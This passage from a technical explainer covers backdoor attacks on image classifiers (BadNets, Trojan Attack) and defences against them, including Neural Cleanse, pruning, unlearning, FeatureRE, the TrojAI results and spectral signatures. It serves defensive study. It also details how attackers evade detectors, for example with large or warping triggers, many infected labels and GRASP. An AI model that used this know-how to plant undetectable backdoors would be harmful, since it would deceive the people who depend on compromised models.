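Wang and colleagues tested the method on four models that they had backdoored using the BadNets method. One classified MNIST digits, one classified German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, and two recognised faces from the YouTube Face and PubFig datasets. They made the PubFig model by transfer learning, retraining the last four layers of a larger face recogniser. Each model's trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered 1% to 2% of the image.

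The other two models came from a different attack. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) wanted to add a backdoor to a published model without its training data. They chose the trigger's shape and position, then picked an internal neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. They used gradient descent on the pixels inside the shape to look for colours that would activate this neuron as strongly as possible. In their example, its activation rose from 0.1 to 10.

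Liu, Ma and colleagues didn't have the original training photographs, so they made substitutes. For each person's label, they started with an average face and altered it until the model assigned it that label with high confidence. The resulting images often looked nothing like the person. They then retrained only the layers after the chosen neuron, using each image both with its own label and with the trigger added and the target label. The attack took minutes to hours.

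A BadNets attacker chooses a trigger pattern and trains the network to respond to it. The Trojan Attack instead designs the trigger to strongly activate a neuron already in the network, so retraining mainly has to strengthen the link from that neuron to the target label. Arbitrary logos worked poorly when Liu, Ma and colleagues tried them as triggers, because a logo tended to have a small effect on many neurons rather than a large effect on a few.

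The six backdoored models performed as follows on clean and triggered images:

| Model | Labels | Trigger | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4 × 4 square | 98.54% | 98.88% | 99.90% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 4 × 4 square | 96.51% | 96.83% | 97.40% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 5 × 5 square | 97.50% | 98.14% | 97.20% |
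| PubFig | 65 | 24 × 24 square | 95.69% | 98.31% | 97.03% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | Square, 7% of image | 70.80% | 77.2% | 99.90% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | Text and symbol, 7% of image | 71.40% | 77.2% | 97.60% |

Neural Cleanse distinguished all the infected models from the clean ones by their anomaly index, which was above 3 for every infected model and below 2 for every clean one. In each infected model, the reconstructed trigger was smallest for the true target label. Wang and colleagues ran the search on training images, then repeated it with half of the test images and found the same separation, so the method can also work for users who download a model without its training data.

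However, the comparison covers only six infected models and five clean ones (the two Trojan models started from the same clean face recogniser). Wang and colleagues also overstate the result when they interpret an index above 3 as a probability of more than 99.7% that a model is infected. That figure is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its centre. The probability that a particular model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoored models are and how many labels the defender has checked.

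Larger tests of later methods suggest that detection is good but imperfect. Reese and colleagues report trigger reconstruction results from three teams in their programme, measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. In the image classification rounds, two teams scored between 0.86 and 0.93 and the third scored between 0.61 and 0.71, so the details of the search evidently matter a good deal.

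Identifying the infected label was harder than detecting that a model was infected. In four of the six models, Neural Cleanse flagged only the true target label. It also flagged one uninfected label in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face.

Chance alone is not a convincing explanation for the false alarms. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of uninfected labels would lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, or about 29 of the 1,282 in YouTube Face, but the clean version of the model had no label with so small a trigger. Wang and colleagues argue that the 23 labels are more vulnerable than the rest and that a user would want to know about them. A user who wants only the attacker's target can start with the label that has the smallest trigger, which was the target in all six cases.

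### The cost of checking every label

The search runs once per label, so its running time grows with the number of labels. For YouTube Face, it took an average of 14.6 seconds per label on one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. For the larger Trojan models, Wang and colleagues estimated that a full check could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues reduced this by stopping most of the searches early. Gradient descent finds a rough version of each trigger within a few iterations and uses the remaining iterations to refine it. The defender can therefore run all the searches together for a short time, rank the labels by trigger size after each iteration and track the 100 labels with the smallest triggers. After about ten iterations, roughly 80 of these 100 labels stayed the same from one iteration to the next. Wang and colleagues chose to stop once more than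 50 had stayed the same for ten iterations in a row.

The full search then runs only on those 100 labels and another 100 chosen at random. The random labels are necessary because the median and the MAD should describe ordinary labels, and the 100 most suspicious ones alone would skew both.

For YouTube Face, the short searches took 35 minutes and the full ones 44, for a total of 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. The check found the infected label with almost the same anomaly index, 3.92 compared with 3.91, and produced nine false alarms instead of 23. Wang and colleagues also used this faster version for the results on the Trojan models and their clean original.

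### How close the reconstructed triggers are

A reconstructed trigger can activate the backdoor without matching the attacker's pattern. All the reconstructed triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, as expected from a search for patterns that work. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the reconstructed triggers with the originals by appearance and by the neurons they activated.

Neural Cleanse listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to each trigger compared with clean images. The overlap in the table below is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no neurons in common.

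| Model | Norm of true trigger | Norm of reconstructed trigger | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.117 |

In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the true one and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, and in the models that used colour images, many of the rest were not white. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks had not learned the square's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on size removed pixels the backdoor didn't need. In the PubFig model, the reconstructed trigger had less than a third of the original's norm, although the two activated much the same neurons.

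The reconstructed Trojan triggers were a much worse match. They were in different parts of the image from the originals and did not look like them. Wang and colleagues describe them as at least an order of magnitude smaller, but by the norms they report, the reconstructed trigger was about eleven times smaller for the square and six times smaller for the watermark. The neuron lists had little in common either. On average, the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor were only about half as active with the reconstructed trigger as with the true one, compared with 74% to 89% as active in the BadNets models.

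The way the attackers built these backdoors probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues think that retraining aimed at a few chosen neurons also affected others, so many patterns could set off the same backdoor, and the search returned the smallest. The mismatch doesn't hurt detection and may even help, because a smaller trigger makes the target label stand out more. But it is a problem when the defender uses the reconstructed trigger to find and remove the parts of the network that respond to the real one.

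### Filtering and pruning

The simplest use of a reconstructed trigger is to filter incoming images. The defender finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the trigger, and rejects any image that makes their average activation too high. Filtering leaves the model unchanged, and Wang and colleagues intended it mainly as protection while the user prepares a repair.

The filter catches more triggered images if the user is willing to reject more clean ones. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models. Rejecting 5% of clean images would be a nuisance for a face scanner at a door, and it might be unacceptable in a car that has to read every sign.

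The defender can also prune the backdoor's neurons. Wang and colleagues found that the method in *Fine-Pruning*, which does not use the trigger, quickly damaged their traffic-sign model. With a reconstructed trigger, they could rank neurons by how much more active each was on triggered images than on clean ones, prune the highest-ranked first and stop when the model no longer responded to the reconstructed trigger.

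In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The highest-ranked 1% of neurons were enough for the attack to work when Wang and colleagues silenced all the others. But removing only that 1% did not stop the attack, apparently because lower-ranked neurons carried much of the same information.

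Pruning worked much better in some layers than in others. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube Face model has only 160 neurons, and many of them therefore serve both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning this layer reduced the attack success rate to 1.6% but also lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. The two functions were easier to separate in the last convolutional layer, where pruning at most 8% of the neurons brought the attack success rate below 1% in all four BadNets models and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. A defender may have to try several layers to find one that works this well.

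Pruning failed on Trojan Square. After Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A real defender wouldn't have had the attacker's trigger, so they could have measured only the 10.1% and might have concluded that the model was nearly safe.

### Unlearning

The most successful repair was unlearning, in which the defender retrains the model to give correct labels even when the trigger is present. To do this, the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to some clean images, as a BadNets attacker would, but keeps their correct labels.

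Wang and colleagues took a random 10% of the original training data and added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images. For the traffic-sign model, this came to about 3,500 images, some 700 of them with the trigger. PubFig had so few images that they used its whole training set. They then trained each model for one epoch, a single pass through the set. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the attacker's true trigger and with no trigger. The table gives the success rate of the true trigger after each kind of retraining.

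| Model | Before | Reconstructed trigger | True trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger reduced the attack success rate to 6.70% or less in every model. Unlearning with the true trigger, which a defender would not have, usually worked slightly better. Clean accuracy rose in four of the six models and fell most in the traffic-sign model, from 96.51% to 92.91%. Most of that loss probably came from retraining on a small sample rather than from the trigger, since the same model's accuracy fell to 92.02% when Wang and colleagues retrained it on clean images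 alone.

Unlearning also worked on the Trojan models, where the reconstructed trigger was a poor copy of the original. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlearning has an advantage over pruning because training determines which individual weights change, whereas pruning removes whole neurons the defender chooses. But retraining on clean images alone removed most of the backdoor's effect in these two models, so they are weak evidence that unlearning works with a poor copy of the trigger.

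The procedure takes more computing time than pruning, but one to two orders of magnitude less than training a model from scratch. Repairing a wrongly flagged label also does little harm. When Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to the labels that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged in YouTube Face and Trojan Square, clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. So a user who can't tell which flagged label is the real target can repair them all.

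A low success rate for one trigger doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that after unlearning had reduced the original trigger's success rate to roughly chance, other patterns could often still make the model predict the target class through the same internal direction. They computed these patterns separately for each image.

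### Why clean images alone do not remove a BadNets backdoor

A little more training on clean images did not remove the backdoor from any of the four BadNets models. In each one, the trigger still worked more than 93% of the time afterwards (last column of the table).

One reason is that neurons the clean images never activate do not change, as Liu and colleagues argued when they tried the same repair. The rule for updating weights shows why. Take a neuron with the ReLU function, whose output is a = max(0, w · v + b), where v holds the activations of the layer before it. The gradient that tells the computer how to change its weights is

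∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · v if w · v + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

If the neuron detects a white square and none of the clean images has one, w · v + b is below zero on every clean image. The gradient for the neuron's weights is then also zero on every image, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights the attacker set.

Real backdoors are not always so separate from the rest of the network, and results vary. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on clean images reduced the success rate of a backdoor in a speech recogniser from 77% to 43.5%. When they pruned the model first, fine-tuning reduced it to 2%.

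The *BackdoorBench* comparison of poisoning rates pointed to a second reason, which applies even to neurons that respond to clean images. The factor ∂L/∂a is small when the model is confident and correct, as a good backdoored model is on nearly all clean images. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) gives this as a possible reason why ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights only slightly, fails.

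Unlearning removes both obstacles by training the model on images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. If a model gives the correct label of a clean image a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. Adding the trigger may lower that probability to 0.001, which raises the loss to about 6.9. The trigger also activates the neurons that detect it. The largest corrections therefore go to the weights that connect the trigger with the target label, and one pass through a few thousand images can be enough to remove the backdoor.

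The second explanation may also account for why retraining on clean images repaired the Trojan models so easily. Their backdoors had lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% to about 71%, so the models got many clean images wrong and could still learn from them. After retraining, both models scored 79.5%. Wang and colleagues explain it slightly differently. They point out that the Trojan Attack depends on precise changes to a few neurons, which retraining on clean images can reset. A BadNets attack spreads its changes over all the layers, which makes it harder to undo by accident.

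Later work has also found that retraining on clean data is unreliable. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repair methods, describes tests in which fine-tuning the feature-extracting layers, the final classifier or both was largely ineffective.

Several newer methods try to get the benefit of unlearning without a reconstructed trigger, by disturbing the network so that clean images have something to correct. One approach in the survey gives the final classifier new random weights before fine-tuning the whole model. *BAN* (2024) instead looks for small changes to the weights and offsets that increase the model's error on clean images. In a backdoored network, such changes tend to push images towards the target label, much as the trigger would. The method then trains the model to give correct labels both with and without the changes:

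L(f(x; w, b), y) + λ₂ · L(f(x; (1 + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b), y)

Here w and b are the model's weights and offsets, y is the correct label of image x, δ and ξ are the disturbances, and λ₂ sets how much the disturbed copy counts. Like the triggered images in unlearning, the disturbed copy produces the attacker's error during training, where gradient descent can correct it.

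## Which backdoored classifiers does Neural Cleanse miss?

Neural Cleanse looks for a label with an unusually small reconstructed trigger, so an attacker may avoid detection by using a large trigger, infecting many labels or making the trigger work only on some images. Wang and colleagues tested their method against all three.

More complicated trigger patterns made little difference. With a square of randomly coloured pixels in place of the white square, Neural Cleanse still detected all four BadNets models, and unlearning reduced the attack success rate to less than 4.2%. The method also worked against triangle and checkerboard triggers on traffic signs.

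### Large triggers

The traffic-sign model takes images of 32 × 32 pixels. Wang and colleagues enlarged its trigger, a white square, from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels, and the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed grew too. Neural Cleanse still detected the infected label when the square was up to 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. With larger squares, the infected label's reconstructed trigger was about as large as those of uninfected labels, and the anomaly index fell below the detection threshold of 2.

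The largest trigger Neural Cleanse can detect depends on how large a pattern it takes to make the model assign an uninfected label. Wang and colleagues argue that this size increases with the number of labels, so a large trigger is easier to detect in a model with many labels. The method detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in YouTube Face, which has 1,283 labels, and up to 18% in MNIST, which has ten. But the traffic-sign model has 43 labels and almost the same limit as MNIST, so the number of labels is only a rough guide.

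A person would probably notice a white square covering a fifth of a road sign, but a faint trigger could be just as large by Neural Cleanse's measure, the mask norm, and much harder to see. A pattern blended over a whole 32 × 32 image at 20% strength has a mask norm of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, slightly more than the 196 of a solid 14 × 14 square. Neural Cleanse's search might still find a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor, as it did in the Trojan Attack models.

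### Many infected labels, or only two labels

The outlier test compares each label with the model's other labels, so it works only if most of them are uninfected. In the earlier ten-label example, the infected label had a trigger norm of 12 and an anomaly index of 4.8. Suppose the attacker infects three more labels, whose norms fall to 13, 14 and 15. The median stays at 83.5, but the MAD rises from 10 to 21.5 and the first label's index drops to 2.2. With a fifth infected label, whose norm is 16, that index drops to 0.7 and the test flags no labels.

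Wang and colleagues tested this by giving each infected label its own trigger. The table shows how many infected labels the method could handle and the size limits described above.

| Model | Labels | Largest trigger detected (share of image) | Most infected labels detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 18% | 3 (30%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 19% | 8 (18.6%) |
| PubFig | 65 | – | 24 (36.9%) |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% | 375 (29.2%) |

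The trigger search still worked after the outlier test failed. In the traffic-sign model, every infected label had a smaller reconstructed trigger than any uninfected one, and the reconstructed triggers looked like the originals. A cautious user could inspect these triggers or repair every label. When Wang and colleagues infected all 43 labels and then applied unlearning with all the reconstructed triggers, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

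Infecting many labels can also weaken the attack. In YouTube Face, the average attack success rate began to fall once more than 15.6% of the labels were infected, well before detection failed. The other three models could learn a trigger for every label without losing clean accuracy, so this drawback may not deter an attacker whose model has few labels.

If a model has only two labels, the outlier test can never detect a backdoor. Let the two trigger sizes be a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is (a + b)/2, and both sizes are (b − a)/2 away from it. The MAD is therefore also (b − a)/2, and each label's anomaly index is

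((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

When a classifier has only two labels, the trigger sizes cancel out of the anomaly index. A model with triggers of 3 and 3,000 pixels gets the same index as one with triggers of 99 and 100 pixels. If the sizes are equal, the median absolute deviation is zero and the index is undefined. This affects many useful classifiers, such as those that decide whether a file is malicious.

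With three labels, the test can work, but only if the smallest trigger is at least about three times as far below the middle one in size as the largest is above it. This is because the MAD is then the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes, and the smallest trigger's index must be above 2. A user with a two-label model can still run the search, but they need something else to compare the sizes with, such as results from similar models known to be clean.

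### Several triggers for one label, or one that works on only some images

An attacker can also use several triggers for the same target. Wang and colleagues trained the traffic-sign model to respond to nine triggers, each a white square, with one at each corner, one at each edge and one in the centre. Each worked more than 90% of the time. The search returns only one pattern per label, so a single round of detection and repair removed only one trigger. After three rounds, all nine had success rates below 5%. They differed only in position, which may be why three rounds were enough. A user wouldn't know how many triggers there were, so would have to repeat the search after each repair.

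A source-specific backdoor is harder to find because its trigger works only on images of certain classes. For instance, it might make the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs but not affect other signs. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that sends images of every class to the target label, which the attacker's trigger doesn't do. The smallest pattern that does may be as large as the one for an uninfected label. The all-to-all attack in BadNets causes a similar problem, because its trigger sends each digit to a different label.

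Wang and colleagues' solution is to search separately for each pair of source and target labels, using only images of the source class. They report that this detected a backdoor for one pair of digits in MNIST. But with N labels, the number of searches rises from N to N(N − 1), which is 1,806 for the traffic-sign model and about 1.6 million for YouTube Face. At the 14.6 seconds per search they measured for YouTube Face, checking every pair would take about nine months on one graphics processor. They suggest a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the computation, but leave a detailed evaluation to future work.

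### Triggers that are not a fixed patch

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger as one mask and one pattern that apply to every image. Later attacks use triggers that don't fit this description:

- A style trigger, such as a photo filter, changes the colours of the whole image. The trigger is therefore not small, and each pixel's new colour depends on its old one.
- A warping trigger bends the image slightly. It moves what is already there, so there is no fixed pattern to recover.
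- An input-dependent trigger is different for each image, so a pattern that works on one image may not work on the next.

Direct evidence on Neural Cleanse comes from the work that introduced WaNet, a warping attack. According to Reese and colleagues, a basic version of the attack also taught the model to respond to small pixel-level traces of the warping. In a refined version, the model learned the warp itself, and the triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed were larger and harder to pick out as outliers.

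Tests of similar methods suggest that the problem is general. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022, a different team from Neural Cleanse's) compares several methods that reconstruct triggers. For each attack, the team trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. The table shows how many of the 20 backdoored models each method detected. TABOR, DeepInspect and K-Arm search for a fixed pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. FeatureRE is the team's own method.

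| Trigger | TABOR | DeepInspect | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 5 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Warping | 3 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-dependent | 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |

No method wrongly flagged more than three of the 20 clean models. The older methods found every patch backdoor but missed most of the others.

FeatureRE does better because it looks for regularity in the network's representations instead of in the pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues noticed that triggered images gave similar values in a small group of neurons, whatever else the images showed. The method splits the model into a part A, which turns an image into a representation a, and a part B, which turns the representation into a label. It then searches for a mask m over the neurons that minimises

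L(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), y_t)

where y_t is the suspected target and t holds the average values of the masked neurons on triggered images. The defender doesn't have triggered images, so the method trains a second network at the same time to produce them. It limits how much this network may change an image, how much the masked neurons may vary from one triggered image to another, and how many neurons the mask may cover (5% by default). The trigger can therefore be a patch, a filter or a warp, as long as its effect inside the model is consistent.

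FeatureRE flags a model if the reconstructed backdoor works more than 80% of the time, so it doesn't need an outlier test across labels. It detected nine out of ten models with an all-to-all backdoor. To repair a model, it reverses the sign of the masked neurons' activations. This reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% across five combinations of dataset and attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

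An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the model to mix the trigger's effect with ordinary features. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The attack also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36%, which a buyer might notice. *UNICORN*, a later method that Reese and colleagues describe, also learns how to transform the image while it searches for a mask and pattern. Its reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight attacks, but that figure doesn't measure how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones.

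Even a fixed patch may be hard to find if the attacker interferes with the search. Gradient descent works well partly because a backdoored model's output often changes slowly in the region around triggered images, so the search can refine a rough guess at the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, GRASP, that narrows this region, and it got past gradient-based detectors.

### False alarms from clean models

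Neural Cleanse can also wrongly flag a model trained on clean data. If the model has learned a "natural trojan" from that data, the search may find a small trigger that nobody planted.

Ex-Ray is a method for recognising these natural triggers. Suppose a search has found a pattern that makes the model classify images of class V as class T. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, such that swapping their activations between V and T images also swaps the model's labels. It then does the same for V images with and without the pattern. If the two sets overlap substantially, the pattern probably imitates a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%, according to Reese and colleagues. An attacker might be able to evade the check with a trigger that resembles a real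 feature of the target class.

It is less clear which clean models cause false alarms. The programme's testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In most rounds, which included text models as well as image models, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had more adversarial training, which is training on deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust. But the Ex-Ray paper found that natural triggers were common in models that had no adversarial training. The two findings may be compatible, since a detector can flag a clean model for reasons other than a small natural trigger. The testers didn't establish that adversarial training caused the errors, and the pattern didn't appear in every round.

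### Searching faster or without clean images

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is designed to reconstruct triggers without clean images, access to the model's weights or a separate search for each label. It uses the model's confidence scores to create substitute images for each label, then trains a single network to generate triggers for any label and applies an outlier test much like the one in Neural Cleanse. It ran 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse with 2,622 labels, but was slower on MNIST, which has ten.

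Chen and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse missed traffic-sign triggers of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. In another test, a single trigger made the classifier give each image a label picked at random from a set. Neural Cleanse missed this backdoor with sets of three, five and seven labels, and DeepInspect missed it only with seven. However, Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the substitute images in these tests. With real images, Wang and colleagues had detected triggers of up to 14 × 14 pixels, and Chen and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well when clean data was available. DeepInspect's main advantage therefore applies when users have no clean images or their models have many labels.

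K-Arm searches for a mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse does, but divides the computing time differently. It works on one label at a time and favours labels whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly. It also picks some labels at random to avoid abandoning the target label too early. Reese and colleagues report that this reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another scanner, with slightly better accuracy. In one of their examples, the target label's trigger was still larger than many others until the fifth round of the search. The faster version of Neural Cleanse, which keeps the labels with the smallest triggers after a short search, could miss such a label.

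The search for a trigger is much larger in object detectors, which locate objects as well as label them. In one test with a time limit of ten minutes, existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, averaged 50 hours per model. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It starts with the most suspicious pairs of classes and concentrates on the parts of the image where the model's confidence in the target is rising. Its detection accuracy averaged 0.94 over two rounds, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification.

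### Trigger reconstruction and weight analysis in the TrojAI programme

Many of these methods came out of TrojAI, the US intelligence programme whose final report Reese and colleagues published in January 2026. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams hadn't seen. Most of the work focused on two approaches, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis.

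Weight analysis examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. The defender collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and trains a second classifier to tell them apart by their weights. Checking a new model then takes very little time. But the defender has to obtain or train all the example models, and the classifier gives only a probability, not a trigger that the defender could examine or use to repair the model.

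The table lists ROC-AUC scores for one simple weight-analysis method beside the reported scores for trigger reconstruction in the same rounds. The scores come from different teams, not a controlled comparison.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Street-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

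The first object-detection round used two network designs and one dataset, which suited classifiers trained on example models. The later round was more varied, and the weight-analysis method did barely better than chance. Weight analysis also has trouble with models trained from scratch, because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of MNIST models. But sorting discards information, and it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80 on street-sign classifiers with one common network design.

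Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was "arguably the most successful approach", especially for larger models. Weight analysis worked less well on large models, where a backdoor changes only a small part of the statistics. Trigger reconstruction needed more computing time and careful tuning, and it still worked best on small, consistent triggers.

Detection also depended on how the suspect model was trained. The choice among well-known network designs and datasets often made little difference to detectors' accuracy, but accuracy varied considerably with the number of training epochs, the batch size (how many examples the model sees per training step) and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Detectors also did worse on models with few classes. An attacker who controls training can choose these settings, so a detector's score on one collection of models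 may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a model trained differently. Teams had often tuned their detectors to a particular round, so the detectors scored higher than they would have on unfamiliar models.

In the two rounds where the testers combined detectors from several teams, the combination outperformed combinations from any single team. One of the teams also suggested first using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then using trigger reconstruction to check the suspicious ones and provide evidence of a backdoor.

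## How do spectral signatures expose poisoned training images?

The spectral signatures method looks for poisoned images in the training data, using the representations of a network that the user has trained on those data. Trigger reconstruction and weight analysis instead examine a finished model.

### Two groups under one label

Suppose an attacker takes 250 pictures of planes, adds a small mark to each and labels them "bird". The "bird" class now has 5,250 pictures, of which 5,000 are real birds and 250 are marked planes. The user doesn't know which pictures are the marked planes, or even that there are any.

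The second group can't be detected from the pixels alone. Tran and colleagues tried their method directly on the images, and it failed even when they turned off data augmentation, the random flips and shifts that developers often apply to training images, which would have moved the trigger around. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, for 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. A one-pixel trigger changes three of them, while a bright sky or a dark background changes most of them.

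Training makes the trigger easier to detect. The network gets a low loss on a marked plane only if it outputs "bird", but everything in the picture except the mark points to "plane". The later layers therefore have to represent the mark strongly enough to outweigh the features of the plane. Real bird images don't have the mark, so their representations lack this component. Tran and colleagues offer the intuition, without proof, that any classifier will tend to amplify a trigger in this way because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label.

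*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers some experimental support for this. Huang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, trained one network in the usual way and another without labels, and plotted the poisoned images' representations in two dimensions. The poisoned images formed their own cluster after ordinary training, but lay close to other images of their true class after training without labels. The same happened with the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, in which the poisoned images really do belong to the target class, so the cluster can't be due only to poisoned images showing a different kind of object from the others with their label. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of labels, though, because the label-free method also heavily distorts its training images, which Huang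 and colleagues think damages the trigger.

### The direction of greatest variance

A representation with d numbers is a point in a space with d dimensions, and a class of images is a cloud of such points. The mean of the class is the centre of the cloud. To measure how spread out the cloud is in one direction, take a vector v of length 1 that points that way, subtract the mean μ from each representation a_i, and multiply the result by v. This gives the image's position along v, with the mean at zero. The variance along v is the average of the squared positions:

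(1/n) Σ_(i=1…n) ((a_i − μ) · v)² = vᵀ Σ v

The covariance matrix, written Σ on the right-hand side, is a d × d table that gives the variance in every direction. Its top eigenvector is the direction with the largest variance. Singular value decomposition finds the same vector from the table of centred representations, where it is called the top singular vector. The decomposition also gives a singular value s for this vector, and the variance along it is s²/n.

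Suppose, for example, that each representation has only two numbers and a class has 95 clean images and five poisoned ones. The clean images are centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The poisoned images have the same spread but are centred on (0, 20). The mean of the whole class is then (0, 1). The variance along the first axis is still 9, but along the second it rises from 1 to 20, which makes the second axis the direction of greatest variance. A typical poisoned image is 19 units from the mean along this axis, so its score, the square of that distance, is about 361, compared with an average of about 2 for clean images.

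If the poisoned images are centred on (0, 10) instead, the variance along the second axis rises only to 5.75. The first axis still has the greatest variance, so the method scores the images along that axis. Those scores don't distinguish the two groups, even though the groups are ten standard deviations apart on the second axis.

Simply removing the images furthest from the mean in any direction doesn't work, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, a survey of methods for data that contain false entries. If a cloud of points has a variance of 1 in each of d directions, nearly every point is about √d from the centre, so a false point at that distance looks normal. But a group of false points can move the mean much only if they lie in roughly the same direction. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ, those points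 must be δ/ε from the centre on average, and they add at least ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. Finding the direction of greatest variance therefore exposes the group, even when no single member looks unusual.

In a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues found that positions along the top singular vector separated the two groups. The lengths of the representation vectors overlapped substantially between the groups, and positions along a random direction didn't separate them either.

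### The algorithm

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned samples.
2. Take the images of one class and record each image's representation R(x_i) at a chosen late layer.
3. Calculate the mean representation R̂ of the class and subtract it from each one.
4. Put the centred representations in a table M, with one row per image, and compute its top singular vector v.
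5. Give each image the outlier score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the user expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every class, then train a new network from random weights on the remaining images.

Step 5 has to square the position because the poisoned images may lie on either side of the mean. The first network has the backdoor and is used only to measure the images, so the user throws it away. The second training run takes most of the computation the method needs.

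The algorithm also discards some clean images. With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images in a class, it removes 1.5 × 250 = 375 images. At least 125 of these must be clean, even if the poisoned images all have the highest scores. That is 2.5% of the clean images in the class. But the user doesn't know which class is the target, so the algorithm removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If these include all 250 poisoned images, the other 3,500 are clean, which is 7% of the clean training set.

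The algorithm doesn't test whether the data are poisoned, so it removes as many images from a clean training set as from a poisoned one. The user also has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images without having seen any. One alternative is to remove only images whose scores are well above the class average. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that several parties train jointly, flags images in this way and then applies further steps to them.

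### How far apart the two groups must be

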